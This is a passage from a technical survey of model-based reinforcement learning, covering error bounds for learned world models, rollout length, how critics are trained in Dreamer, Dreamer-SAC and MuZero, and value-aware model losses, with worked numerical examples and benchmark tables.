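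They also used another synthetic problem to measure how quickly each kind of error shrinks with more data. In their fitted curves, doubling the data nearly halves the reward model's squared error but cuts the dynamics model's by only 7%. The reward model predicts a single number, while the dynamics model has to predict a whole state. The exact figures depend on the problem and the networks, but if the pattern is general, most of the error left after training on plenty of data will come from the dynamics model.

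### Why noise averages out and bias does not

Reward errors can also be random or systematic, and averaging over more rollouts reduces only the random kind. Suppose turning right earns 1 and turning left earns 0.8. If every reward comes with random noise of plus or minus 1, single rollouts often favour the wrong turn, but the average difference over many rollouts approaches the true 0.2. If the reward model instead always adds 0.5 to the reward for turning left, left seems to earn 1.3, and more rollouts make the agent more certain that left is better.

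Timor and colleagues prove that reward noise does not change REINFORCE's expected gradient if the noise has mean zero and is independent of the states and actions. REINFORCE multiplies each reward by a term that depends on the states and actions so far, and under these conditions the product of that term and the noise averages zero. The noise does add variance to the gradient estimate, but this extra variance is inversely proportional to the number of rollouts.

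A systematic error b(s, a) has an average effect. Write B for the expected discounted sum of these errors under the policy, g for the correct gradient and $\tilde g$ for the estimate from K rollouts. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde g-g\|^2\right]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\left[\tilde g^{(1)}\right]}{K}+\left\|\nabla_\theta B\right\|^2$$

where $\tilde g^{(1)}$ is the estimate from one rollout. Only the first term shrinks as K grows. The second is zero if changing the policy doesn't change B, for example when the reward model adds the same amount everywhere and all rollouts have the same length.

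The favourable result for noise applies to fresh noise on every reward, such as mistakes by human raters who score each rollout separately. But a trained reward network, even one that learned from noisy labels, makes the same error whenever it receives the same state and action. For an agent that trains on imagined rollouts, most reward error is therefore bias, and using many rollouts does not remove it.

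### How long a rollout should be

So far the model has generated the entire future. Cutting the rollout limits how far model errors can accumulate, but it leaves more of the return to something else. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, gave an influential statement of this trade-off. They consider rollouts of H steps that start from states an older policy reached in the real environment. Write $\varepsilon_m$ for the model's error under the new policy, and $\varepsilon_\pi$ for the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities, both measured as shares of misplaced probability. With their terms collected, and $r_{\max}$ for the largest reward, the bound is

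$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ J^{\text{branch}}(\pi)-\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_\pi+H\,\varepsilon_m\right]$$

Here $J^{\text{branch}}$ is the return when the old policy acts in the real environment up to the branching point and the new policy then acts in the model. Adding one step to the rollout lowers the first term in the brackets by $\gamma^H\varepsilon_\pi$ and raises the second by $\varepsilon_m$, so it helps as long as $\varepsilon_m < \gamma^H\varepsilon_\pi$. With γ = 0.99 and $\varepsilon_\pi$ = 0.1, the best length is 69 steps if $\varepsilon_m$ is 0.05, 11 steps if it is 0.09, and zero if it is 0.1 or more.

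Their first version of the bound always recommended zero steps, which means not using the model at all. They assumed they knew the model's error only on the old policy's data, and added $2\varepsilon_\pi$ to it for the new policy. One more step then always added more to the bound than it removed. To justify using the model, they measured how its error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. The error grew more slowly when the model had more training data, so a well-trained model could be accurate enough for short rollouts.

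In their experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones even though the model was still fairly accurate at that length, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for the agent to learn effectively.

In these experiments, the agent trains its critic on each imagined transition with a one-step target, so every update uses a bootstrap value, whatever the rollout length. The bound does not account for critic error. Its first term covers the effect of having followed an old policy before the rollout began.

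Feinberg, Wan and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Based Value Expansion for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had already included the critic a year earlier. They estimate a state's value as H imagined rewards plus the critic's discounted value for the last imagined state. If MSE is the mean squared error of a value estimate, their bound is

$$\mathrm{MSE}(\hat V_H)\ \le\ c_1^2\,\epsilon^2+(1+c_2\,\epsilon)\,\gamma^{2H}\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{imagined}}(\hat V)$$

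where ε limits the typical distance between imagined and real states over the H steps, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on how smooth the rewards and values are. With a perfect model only the last part remains. At γ = 0.99 and H = 15, $\gamma^{2H}$ is about 0.74, so even perfect predictions remove only 26% of the critic's squared error.

Even that improvement depends on the critic being as accurate on the imagined states at the end of the rollout as on the states it learned from. Feinberg and colleagues warn that a critic trained only on real states from the replay buffer usually isn't, because the current policy leads to different states. In their experiments, this mismatch cancelled the benefit of the imagined rewards even with a perfect model of the dynamics. They therefore also trained the critic on imagined states, which greatly improved performance. The algorithm of Rezende and colleagues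 has the same risk because it doesn't train the last value in the rollout.

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, prove a similar result for an agent that searches for the best H actions in the model instead of training a policy there. The loss compared with the best policy is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[C+\frac{\varepsilon_p}{2}+\gamma^H\varepsilon_v\right]$$

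$C$ combines the effects of model error and grows with that error, $\varepsilon_p$ is the loss from an imperfect search, and $\varepsilon_v$ is the critic's largest error in any state. Looking further ahead therefore helps when the critic is less accurate than the model. Sikchi and colleagues expect the critic to be less accurate when data are scarce, and in their experiments the agent learned from much less data with the search than without it.

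The same reasoning can favour much longer rollouts. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn from a fixed dataset. If the critic overrates an action missing from the data, the agent can't try that action and correct the error. Most methods penalise such actions. Ni and colleagues instead use rollouts of 64 to 512 steps, so that the bootstrap value matters less. With γ = 0.99, its weight would be 0.86 after 15 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512.

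The method stops a rollout when several separately trained models disagree too much about the next state. On 33 datasets it did about as well as the leading cautious methods, and it set new records on 7. Versions with short rollouts failed because they greatly overestimated values. This doesn't contradict the Hopper result, because with a fixed dataset the critic is weaker than the model, and the stopping rule ends rollouts where the model is least certain.

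In an H-step rollout, an early mistake affects all later rewards, so a bound for a one-step model counts the error at step h another H − h times. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) removes this factor with a model that predicts each future step directly from the starting state. This helps if direct predictions don't get much worse with distance. Gupta and Lee choose the stopping point separately for each rollout, and prove that stopping earlier lowers the variance of the target from a given state. They say the signal they use to choose the stopping point is not a proven measure of model error, so its usefulness has to be tested by experiment.

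### When the model ranks policies wrongly

An error in a return matters most when it makes a bad policy look better than a good one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds its definition of model exploitation on such reversals. A model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

$$J(\pi)>J(\pi')\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi)$$

The confounded model of AvoidFuzzyBear made this kind of mistake when it ranked hugging every bear above staying at home.

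The main theorem concerns sets of policies that include every small variation of at least one policy. On such a set, any model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as their real returns do or gives them all the same return.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. Suppose that making action A slightly more likely in one state raises the real return at a rate of 2, and making action B slightly more likely in another state raises it at a rate of 1. In the model, the rates are 1 for A and 2 for B. If an agent makes B more likely and A less likely by the same small amount, its return rises in the model and falls in reality, so the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair.

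A change like this exists at every policy unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. In a finite problem, the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so if the gradients point in the same direction throughout a small region, they do so everywhere. The model would then rank all policies correctly.

The theorem still applies when the agent is limited to the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best, or to the set of nearly deterministic policies. A short list of candidate policies can be safe. The paper gives an example of three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order, but it gives no general test for which lists are safe.

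This result has limited practical significance because it includes reversals as small as a billionth of a point and doesn't show that training will find the reversed pair. The paper therefore also defines a model as ε-exploitable if two policies exist such that the first is better by more than ε in reality and the second is better by more than ε in the model.

The simulation lemma limits when this can happen. If the two rankings disagree by more than ε each way, the model must be wrong by more than ε about at least one of the policies. So if Lobel and Parr's bound is at most ε, no such pair exists. Solving for the discount factor, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no reward error, gives the safe horizon:

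$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \le\ \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\varepsilon_P}}{2}$$

"Horizon" here means 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that carry significant weight in the return, not the length of a rollout. If a reversal of 1 point is acceptable and the model assigns at most 1% of the probability to the wrong outcomes, the safe horizon is 11 steps, or a γ of about 0.91. At a γ of 0.99, the same tolerance requires a model error of at most about one in 10,000. At DreamerV3's γ of 0.997, a tolerance of 1% of the largest possible return requires a model error of at most about one in 33,000.

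A learned model of camera images is unlikely to be that accurate in every state. Dreamer still works well on many tasks, so this guarantee can't explain its success. The formula is tight only for the worst possible environment, in which a single mistake can end all further reward. Experiments are needed to measure how much trained policies exploit their models.

### Whether the bounds cover the bootstrap value

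Most of these results compare complete returns, but an agent that cuts its rollouts short ranks policies partly by the critic's values. The critic's errors can therefore change the ranking even with a perfect model, for which the safe horizon is infinite. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the critic overrates the end of the left corridor by 1. Discounted over 15 steps, this error adds 0.86 to the imagined return for turning left. If turning right is actually better by 0.5, the agent still turns left.

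| Result | Learned value at the end of the rollout | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lobel and Parr | No | Limits on the model's error in every state |
| Timor and colleagues | No | Deterministic, smooth dynamics and an infinite imagined return |
| Janner and colleagues | No | Limits on model error and on the change in policy |
| Feinberg and colleagues | Yes, through its average squared error on imagined states | Deterministic dynamics, smooth rewards and values, known reward function |
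| Sikchi and colleagues | Yes, through its largest error in any state | The agent plans with the model instead of training a policy in it |
| *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* | No | Finitely many states and actions, all fully observed |

The two bounds that include a learned value take its error as given. They do not cover how that error arises or how training on imagined returns can increase it. They also assume that imagined and real states are of the same type, so that one critic can evaluate both.

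The algorithm of Rezende and colleagues estimates the value of the last state with the separate function $V_h$, so neither bound applies directly. But the value-consistency penalty limits how far $V_h$ can be from the average real-state value. At a given simulation state, the average penalty is at least the square of that distance, so if the penalty averages 4, $V_h$ is within 2 of the average real-state value. At γ = 0.99, a distance of 2 adds at most 1.72 to the error of a 15-step return. Any error in the real-state values is additional, and the limit holds only for recorded action sequences.

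## Benchmark experiments on how the critic is trained

The size of a critic's errors depends on what it learns from. An experiment can test this by changing only the critic's training, but most published comparisons also change the length of the rollouts or the data that the policy learns from.

### With and without a critic

In the first Dreamer paper, Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer, at several horizons, with two alternatives that use the same kind of world model. One was the version without a critic, whose policy maximises only the rewards inside the rollout. The other was PlaNet, which has neither a policy nor a critic and searches for good actions at every step. They used 20 simulated control tasks with camera images, with five training runs for each. At a horizon of 20 steps, Dreamer did better than both alternatives on 16 tasks and tied on the other four. It also performed well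 with short horizons.

The critic mattered least on tasks that Hafner and colleagues call reactive, such as making a two-legged robot walk, where an agent can do well by looking only slightly ahead. PlaNet scored 945 out of 1,000 on that task, close to Dreamer's 962. On a task where a one-legged robot must hop, PlaNet scored 0.4 and Dreamer 369. Part of this gap may come from PlaNet's search, but the agent that learned a policy without a critic was similarly shortsighted.

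A large effect is unsurprising, because with γ = 0.99 and a constant reward, an agent without a critic ignores 82% of a state's value at this horizon. The experiment therefore shows that some estimate of later reward is much better than none, but not how accurate the estimate has to be. A critic with sizeable errors at the end of the rollout could also have done much better than no critic.

This early critic learned only from imagined returns, and Hafner and colleagues found that it didn't need a slowly changing copy of itself to stabilise its targets. DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, which were used on many more kinds of task, both added one. A critic design that works on smooth control problems may not be enough elsewhere.

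### Real targets for imagined states

Another 2019 agent, from *Imagined Value Gradients* (Byravan, Springenberg and colleagues), came closer to the value-consistency penalty. It learned to lift and stack blocks with a simulated robot arm, using two cameras and the arm's joint sensors. It has a single value function and a single policy for both states encoded from real observations and imagined states. It improves the policy by backpropagating through n-step values that start at an encoded state. Each later step of the rollout also contributes to the gradient, so the policy learns to act in both kinds of state.

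The value function learns while the model retraces a recorded trajectory. In the notation used so far, its loss at each simulated step is

$$L_V = \frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid h_t)}\left(r_{t+1}+\gamma\,V_{\text{slow}}(s_{t+1})-V(h_t)\right)^2$$

Here μ is the policy that collected the data, and $V_{\text{slow}}$ is a periodically updated copy of the value function. The target for the simulation state $h_t$ is the real reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next real state. If that reward was 1, the next state's value is 5 and γ is 0.9, the target is 5.5, whatever the model predicted. The fraction in front gives less weight to actions that the current policy would rarely choose. In practice, Byravan and colleagues use a multi-step version of this target and cap the weights.

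The penalty of Rezende and colleagues would instead pull $V(h_t)$ towards $V(s_t)$, the value of the real state at the same moment. If the value function fits the real data, $V(s_t)$ equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the two targets agree on average. They differ when the value function is wrong. The target in *Imagined Value Gradients* includes a real reward at every update, so the error can shrink, whereas the penalty only copies the error from one value to the other.

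Byravan and colleagues did not test this target against an alternative. Their ablations, on stacking a red block on a blue one, changed how the rollout's length affects the policy update. The agent normally averages the gradients of the 1-step, 2-step and longer returns, up to N steps. With this average it learned stably at N = 0, 1, 5 and 20, and learning got faster up to N = 5 but no faster after that. When they used only the N-step return, the agent learned more slowly at N = 5 and failed completely at N = 20.

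Averaging reduces the influence of everything late in the rollout. At N = 20, the longest return has a weight of 5%, compared with 38% in a lambda-return with λ = 0.95. Byravan and colleagues suspect that model errors accumulated over the 20 steps. That is plausible, but the average also gives less weight to the value at the last step, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. It covers only one task, and the paper doesn't report how many training runs it used.

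### How DreamerV3 adds real rewards

DreamerV3 trains its critic mainly on imagined returns, but also applies a loss to replayed real trajectories. Hafner and colleagues added this loss to improve the critic in environments where rewards are hard to predict. If the model fails to predict a rare reward, the imagined returns omit it, and a critic trained only on those returns can't learn to account for it.

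The loss reuses the rollouts that the agent generates anyway:

1. The model infers an agent state $s_t$ at each of the 64 steps of a replayed sequence.
2. From each of these states, the agent imagines 15 steps with its current policy and computes the lambda-return at the start of the rollout. Call this number $b_t$. It serves as a value annotation for the replayed state.
3. The program works backwards along the real sequence and combines the recorded rewards with the annotations:

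$$R_t = r_{t+1}+\gamma\,c_{t+1}\left[(1-\lambda)\,b_{t+1}+\lambda R_{t+1}\right],\qquad R_T=b_T$$

4. The critic learns to predict $R_t$ from $s_t$. This loss has a weight of 0.3, and the loss on imagined trajectories has a weight of 1.

The formula is the ordinary lambda-return, except that it uses recorded rewards and continuation flags $c$, and the annotations replace the critic's direct output. PyTorch's *DreamerV3ValueLoss* implements the same scheme. It pairs each replayed state with the next step's reward and bootstraps from each state's first imagined return.

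Suppose an agent picks up an item between $s_1$ and $s_2$ and receives a reward of 10, which the model fails to predict. The imagined returns are $b_1 = 3$ and $b_2 = 5$, the recorded sequence ends at $s_2$, and for simplicity γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
R_2 &= b_2 = 5 \\
R_1 &= 10 + 0.9\times(0.5\times 5+0.5\times 5) = 14.5 \\
R_0 &= 0 + 0.9\times(0.5\times 3+0.5\times 14.5) \approx 7.9
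\end{aligned}
$$

The critic now has two targets at $s_1$: 3 from imagination and 14.5 from the recorded rewards. With weights of 1 and 0.3, it would settle at about 5.7, which is still far too low but nearly twice the purely imagined value. Later rollouts that pass through similar states will also have higher returns, because those returns are computed partly from the critic's values.

A drawback of the recorded rewards is that they come from an older policy. With λ = 0.95, $R_t$ depends mostly on the next 20 or so real steps, and the current policy might act differently in any of them. If the old policy walked off a ledge that the new one avoids, $R_t$ is too low. Byravan and colleagues correct for this with the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities. Hafner and colleagues describe no such ratio and rely on the annotations, which come from the current policy.

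The annotations also carry the model's errors into the real returns. Suppose the model predicts every reward 0.01 too high, the critic's error is the same in all states, and the critic settles at the weighted average of its two targets. With DreamerV3's settings and no replay loss, the critic's values would end up 3.3 too high. The replay loss would reduce this error to about 2.6. The real rewards remove only about a quarter of the error because they cover a limited stretch of the future, and imagined returns supply the rest of the return. The loss should therefore help much more when the model misses a large reward in a few places than when it has a small bias everywhere.

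### The missing ablation

Hafner and colleagues explain why they use the replay loss but name no experiment that removes it, either in their discussion of the 14-task ablations or elsewhere. DreamerV3's results, from five training runs on most benchmarks and ten in Minecraft, are for the whole agent, so they don't show whether the replay loss improves its scores or on which tasks.

Given the stated purpose, tasks with rare or surprising rewards should benefit, and tasks where the model predicts the reward at every step should benefit little. The published scores don't test this expectation.

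In one of the 14-task experiments, Hafner and colleagues stopped the gradients of the reward and value predictions from shaping the model's latent states, and found that these gradients helped on some of the tasks. The replay loss may be one source of these gradients, since in the PyTorch version its gradient can pass through the critic into the model. But the experiment also removes the reward gradients and leaves the critic's own training in place, so it doesn't test whether real rewards make the critic more accurate.

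Later work has kept the loss without testing it. Morihira and colleagues used it in R2-Dreamer at the same weight, 0.3, because they wanted to change only the model. Anyone who runs the missing comparison will need to specify which version of DreamerV3 they used, because the presets in the maintained code can differ from the paper's protocol, according to PyTorch.

The evidence is better for having the critic predict probabilities over a set of possible values. Hafner and colleagues found this important in their ablations. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) reports a significant benefit from it in another agent, Simulus, across Atari games, continuous control and Craftax, a game that combines a grid map with numerical features. Both works apply the technique to reward and return prediction together, so the gain might come from a better reward model,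 a better critic or both.

### One anchored critic or two linked value functions

DreamerV3's replay loss and the value-consistency penalty both use recorded trajectories to keep imagined values realistic, but they correct different errors.

| Method | Value functions | What the value of a simulation state learns from | Where real rewards enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byravan and colleagues | One | A real reward and the value of the next real state | In the target for the simulation state |
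| DreamerV3 | One | Imagined returns | In an extra target for real states |
| Rezende and colleagues | Two | Imagined returns and the real-state value at the same step | Only through the model's reward predictions |

In the earlier example of the missed reward of 10, both value functions in the algorithm of Rezende and colleagues learn from imagined returns that omit this reward. Both could settle at 3 for the moment before the agent picks up the item. The penalty would then be zero, even though the recorded rewards imply a value of 14.5. DreamerV3's loss reflects the discrepancy because it uses the reward that the agent received.

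In the opposite case, the critic is right about real states and wrong about simulated ones. Suppose it correctly values a real state at 14.5 but values the simulated state for the same moment at 9, because the two states have different representations. The replay loss doesn't include this error, since it is never computed on that simulated state. Without the penalty, the 9 can be corrected only if the network generalizes from the real state to the simulated one, which requires the KL losses to have made the two similar enough. The penalty compares the two values directly and would pull the 9 up.

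An agent could use both the replay loss and the penalty. DreamerV3 would need extra rollouts that follow the recorded actions, since only those have a real state to match at the end. The replay loss would then keep the real-state values close to real rewards, and the penalty would extend this correction to the simulation states. The target of Byravan and colleagues does both in one loss, which makes the lack of an ablation for it more regrettable.

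Adding a second value predictor doesn't by itself provide either correction. *MuDreamer* (2024), a Dreamer variant without image reconstruction, has a value predictor as a branch of its model and a separate critic. Both are trained to predict lambda-returns, but the critic's returns use imagined rewards. A more accurate value branch therefore helps the critic only indirectly, by improving the latent states the critic takes as input.

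### Different targets for real and imagined data

*Dreamer-SAC* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) varies the critic's training more directly, in a driving agent that combines Dreamer's recurrent model with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience. SAC has two critics that each estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, and it uses the lower estimate to reduce overestimation. It also adds a bonus for varied actions.

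Write $\bar V$ for the value that these critics give to an action from the current policy, including the bonus. Leaving out the continuation flags, the targets for real and imagined data are

$$
\begin{aligned}
y_t^{\text{real}} &= r_{t+1}+\gamma\,\bar V(s_{t+1}) \\
y_t^{\text{imagined}} &= \sum_{k=1}^{n}\gamma^{k-1}\hat r_{t+k}+\gamma^{n}\,\bar V(h_{t+n})
\end{aligned}
$$

where n is the number of steps left in the rollout. One-step targets suit old data because the critic takes the recorded action as an input and the current policy supplies the next one. Nothing in the target depends on what the old policy did afterwards. In an imagined rollout the current policy chose every action, so the agent can add up several rewards without this problem. DreamerV3 does the opposite on its real data, where it uses many recorded rewards in a row.

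Li and colleagues tested the agent in a driving simulator, on a curving multi-lane highway with other traffic, with 40,000 real steps of training. Five of their configurations bear on the critic:

| Rollout length | Also trains on real data | Target on imagined data | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | One-step | 167.3 |
| 1 | Yes | One-step | 226.2 |
| 5 | No | n-step | 347.5 |
| 5 | Yes | One-step | 331.6 |
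| 5 | Yes | n-step | 371.4 |

Adding real data raised the return by 35% with one-step rollouts, but by only 7% with five-step rollouts. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to longer rollouts providing more imagined samples. Using n-step targets instead of one-step targets on the imagined data raised the return by 12%. Of these experiments, this one best isolates the effect of the critic's target, because the model, the data and the rollout length stay the same.

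The evidence is limited. All the returns come from one driving scenario. Each is an average over 50 trajectories, which doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs, and a difference of 7% could easily be within that variation. The real data also train the policy, so their benefit may not come from a better critic.

The experiment on rollout length has a similar complication, because longer rollouts also reduce the share of real data. The average return was −2.6 without rollouts, 371.4 with 5-step rollouts and 285.6 with 20-step rollouts. Without rollouts, the car learned to stand still to avoid the penalty for crashing. The agent starts a rollout from every real state, so a horizon of H gives it H imagined samples for each real one. Going from 5 steps to 20 therefore cuts the share of real data from one sixth to one twenty-first.

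The critic's estimates were highest with 20-step rollouts, even though the car earned less reward than with five-step ones. Li and colleagues conclude that long rollouts make the critic too optimistic. To look for the cause, they replayed 512 recorded trajectories in the model with the same actions. The average error of the predicted rewards grew from 0.86 at the first step to 3.70 at the fifth. The model also predicted crashes and similar failures too often, which by itself would make values too low. The optimism may therefore come from the critic, or from a policy that has found situations the model overrates, and replaying recorded actions can't reveal either cause.

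Dreamer-SAC also beat DreamerV3, which reached a return of 189.2. On a road three times as long, DreamerV3 drove faster, at 40 km/h compared with 26 km/h for Dreamer-SAC, and had nearly twice as many collisions per kilometre. Li and colleagues suggest that training only on imagined experience made DreamerV3 too aggressive. However, the two agents also use different critics and policy updates. Li and colleagues describe their DreamerV3 as learning entirely from imagined rollouts, so it may have lacked DreamerV3's usual replay loss, which is meant to bring real rewards into the critic.

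In the replayed trajectories, the cosine similarity between the predicted and the real recurrent state, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was only 0.44 after one step and 0.37 after five. A single critic learns from both kinds of state and has to generalise across them, but no loss in Dreamer-SAC compares its value for a real state with its value for the simulated state at the same moment.

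## Benchmark experiments on losses that make model and value agree

Some agents, unlike Dreamer-SAC, have a loss that compares the value of a simulated state with real experience from the same time step. Most of them use this loss to train the model as well as the critic, so if a predicted state has the wrong value, training can change the predicted state itself.

### MuZero's loss

MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), trains its model with a loss that makes model and value agree. The model turns an observation into a hidden state, then predicts each next hidden state from the last. These states don't have to resemble the game, so the model can learn any dynamics that help with planning.

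During training, the program unrolls the model from a real state $s_t$ along the actions that the agent actually took. In the form that Farquhar and colleagues give, and with $h_t = s_t$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{MuZero}}=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell_r\left(r_{t+k},\hat r_{t+k}\right)+\ell_v\left(G_{t+k},V(h_{t+k})\right)+\ell_\pi\left(\pi^{\text{search}}_{t+k},\pi(h_{t+k})\right)\right]$$

Each ℓ measures how far a prediction is from its target. The value target $G_{t+k}$ is an n-step return made of recorded rewards and a bootstrap value. MuZero obtains both the bootstrap value and the policy target by searching with its model.

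The gradient from an error in $V(h_{t+3})$ reaches the value function, the three model steps that produced $h_{t+3}$, and the encoder that produced $s_t$. No term in the loss compares $h_{t+3}$ with $s_{t+3}$.

MuZero set a new record on Atari games and was superhuman at Go, chess and shogi. These results are for the whole agent, including its search, so they don't isolate the effect of the value loss. DeepMind (2020) also describes MuZero Reanalyze, a variant that used the learned model to re-plan past episodes 90% of the time in Atari tests.

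The principle behind such models is value equivalence, a term that Farquhar and colleagues take from work by Grimm and colleagues. A model is value-equivalent for a policy and a value function V if, from every state,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[r+\gamma V(s')\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\left[\hat r+\gamma V(h')\right]$$

In the earlier example, the robot opens a door and finds a charger half the time. The room is worth 10 with a charger and 2 without. A model that always predicts a room worth 6 is value-equivalent here, even though no such room exists.

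### Value-aware model learning

Value-aware model learning aims at this equality directly. Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023), in *λ-models*, study a version called IterVAML, which Farahmand introduced in 2018. For a state k steps into the rollout, its loss is

$$L_{\text{VAML}}=\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\left[V(h_{t+k})\right]-\mathrm{sg}\left(V(s_{t+k})\right)\right)^2$$

This is almost the same as the penalty of Rezende and colleagues, but the gradient updates different parameters. IterVAML keeps the value function fixed and trains the model to predict states with the right average value. The value function learns separately, from n-step returns in the model.

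Earlier researchers had found IterVAML unstable and called it impractical. Voelcker and colleagues traced much of the problem to models that predict observations directly. IterVAML trained stably on simulated robots when the model used a latent state and an additional loss that pulled predicted latent states towards encoded ones. Without either, none of its eight runs on the humanoid got past 100,000 steps.

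Value-aware losses helped only on hard tasks. Both IterVAML and MuZero's loss gave a decisive gain over an agent whose model learned only to match latent states on the humanoid, but not on a two-legged walker or a four-legged robot. This fits the theory that value-aware losses help most when the model is too small, or has too little data, to predict everything.

### Why MuZero's loss is biased when the model samples

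Voelcker and colleagues also prove that MuZero's loss can lead to wrong values in an environment with random outcomes, even if the model is perfect. In their proof, the model samples the simulated state separately from the real outcome used for the target, so the two can differ even though both have the right probabilities.

The robot shows how this happens. Suppose its model correctly finds a charger behind half the doors. Four combinations are then equally likely:

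| Simulated room | Real room | Target for the simulated room's value |
|---|---|---|
| Charger | Charger | 10 |
| Charger | No charger | 2 |
| No charger | Charger | 10 |
| No charger | No charger | 2 |

The average target is 6 for both simulated rooms, so the value function learns 6 for both. This gives an average squared loss of 16, while the correct values of 10 and 2 would give 32. If the value function also trains on real rooms, with equal weight, it learns 8 and 4.

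The average over the two rooms is still 6, so a rollout that ends there has the right bootstrap value on average. The harm comes when the agent has to choose an action in a particular room. Suppose the robot can leave for a reward of 5. It should stay only if the room has a charger, but it always stays because it values both rooms at 6.

Stopping the gradient through the target doesn't remove this bias, because the mismatch is between the two random outcomes. More data doesn't remove it either.

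Voelcker and colleagues compared MuZero's loss with IterVAML on 16 small random problems with 50 states each, using enough data and a large enough model to learn the dynamics accurately. When each state had one likely successor, with probability 0.75, and nine unlikely ones, the value error was 2.51 with MuZero's loss and 0.0027 with IterVAML. When each state had only one successor, the errors were 0.0048 and 0.0023. Replacing MuZero's value update with ordinary value learning from the model made the two methods perform almost identically, which is good evidence that the value update caused the error.

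They also added random noise to the actions of the simulated humanoid. With strong noise, MuZero's loss did no better than matching latent states alone, while IterVAML kept some of its advantage. This is weaker evidence for the bias because the experiment used a deterministic latent model, and later analysis found that the bias occurs only with models that sample.

### A narrower claim, and a correction

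*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) calls a loss calibrated if minimising it can't lead to a wrong solution when a right one is available. By this standard, MuZero's loss is calibrated for deterministic models but not for sampling models, whether or not the environment is random.

A deterministic model avoids the bias because it predicts one latent state behind the door, which can represent the average outcome. The value function can learn 6 for that state without changing the values of the two real rooms. A state with value 6 always exists if the state space is connected and the value function is continuous, since a function that takes the values 2 and 10 must then also take the value 6. The proof covers only one step, and it doesn't show that training will find the state.

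With a sampling model, the model itself can also go wrong. IterVAML averages the values of all simulated outcomes before comparing them with the real one. If a program instead compares one simulated sample with one real sample, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(V(h)-V(s))^2\right]=\left(\mathbb{E}[V(h)]-\mathbb{E}[V(s)]\right)^2+\mathrm{Var}[V(h)]+\mathrm{Var}[V(s)]$$

Only the squared difference of the averages should matter, but the model can also reduce the loss by making its predictions less varied. Suppose 60% of the doors have a charger behind them. A correct model has an expected loss of 0 + 15.36 + 15.36 = 30.72. A model that always predicts a charger has an expected loss of 10.24 + 0 + 15.36 = 25.6, so training favours it, even though it puts the average value at 10 instead of 6.8.

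The remedy is to draw at least two samples from the model, estimate the variance of their values, and subtract it from the loss. In the example, the correct model then has a loss of 15.36 and the overconfident one has a loss of 25.6. On 1,000 small random problems, the corrected loss reliably gave the lowest value errors, except where the environment was nearly deterministic.

For MuZero, the correction makes the mean value of the simulated rooms correct but can still leave the values of individual rooms wrong. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the critic with an ordinary value update.

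Voelcker and colleagues tested the correction on seven simulated control tasks with humanoid and dog bodies. With the MuZero-style loss, it clearly improved results on the humanoid tasks but had less effect on the dog tasks. Sampling models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. They suggest that randomness makes it harder for the critic to exploit the model's errors. Switching to a deterministic model avoids the bias but may therefore make those errors easier to exploit.

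### Matching the values of all actions

In *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Kang and colleagues use value matching to help an agent learn better from few real steps. The agent learns action values Q(s, a) from stored experience and uses the model only to shape the latent states, not to plan or to train its policy on imagined rollouts.

The program starts from a real state, follows the recorded actions for several steps in the model, and compares the values of all possible actions in the simulated and real states:

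$$L_{\text{VCR}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\left(Q(h_{t+k},a)-y_{t+k}(a)\right)^2$$

The target $y$ is an n-step return with real rewards for the action the agent took. For every other action, it is the real state's value $Q(s_{t+k},a)$, with a stop-gradient. The Atari agent predicts probabilities over a set of possible values, so it uses a loss on distributions instead of the squared difference. The gradient reaches the value function, the model and the encoder.

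Yue and colleagues built on an existing agent, SPR, which trains its model to match latent states, and they kept that loss because values are inaccurate early in training. On 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps of play each, they report the average over the middle half of all runs, on a scale where 100% is human performance. Their tests of alternative losses are the most informative part:

| Loss added to SPR | Score |
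|---|---|
| None | 33.7% |
| Match the taken action's value to its real-state value | 30.9% |
| Match all actions' values to their real-state values | 34.0% |
| Match all, but use the real return for the taken action | 39.7% |
| Predict the reward | 35.4% |

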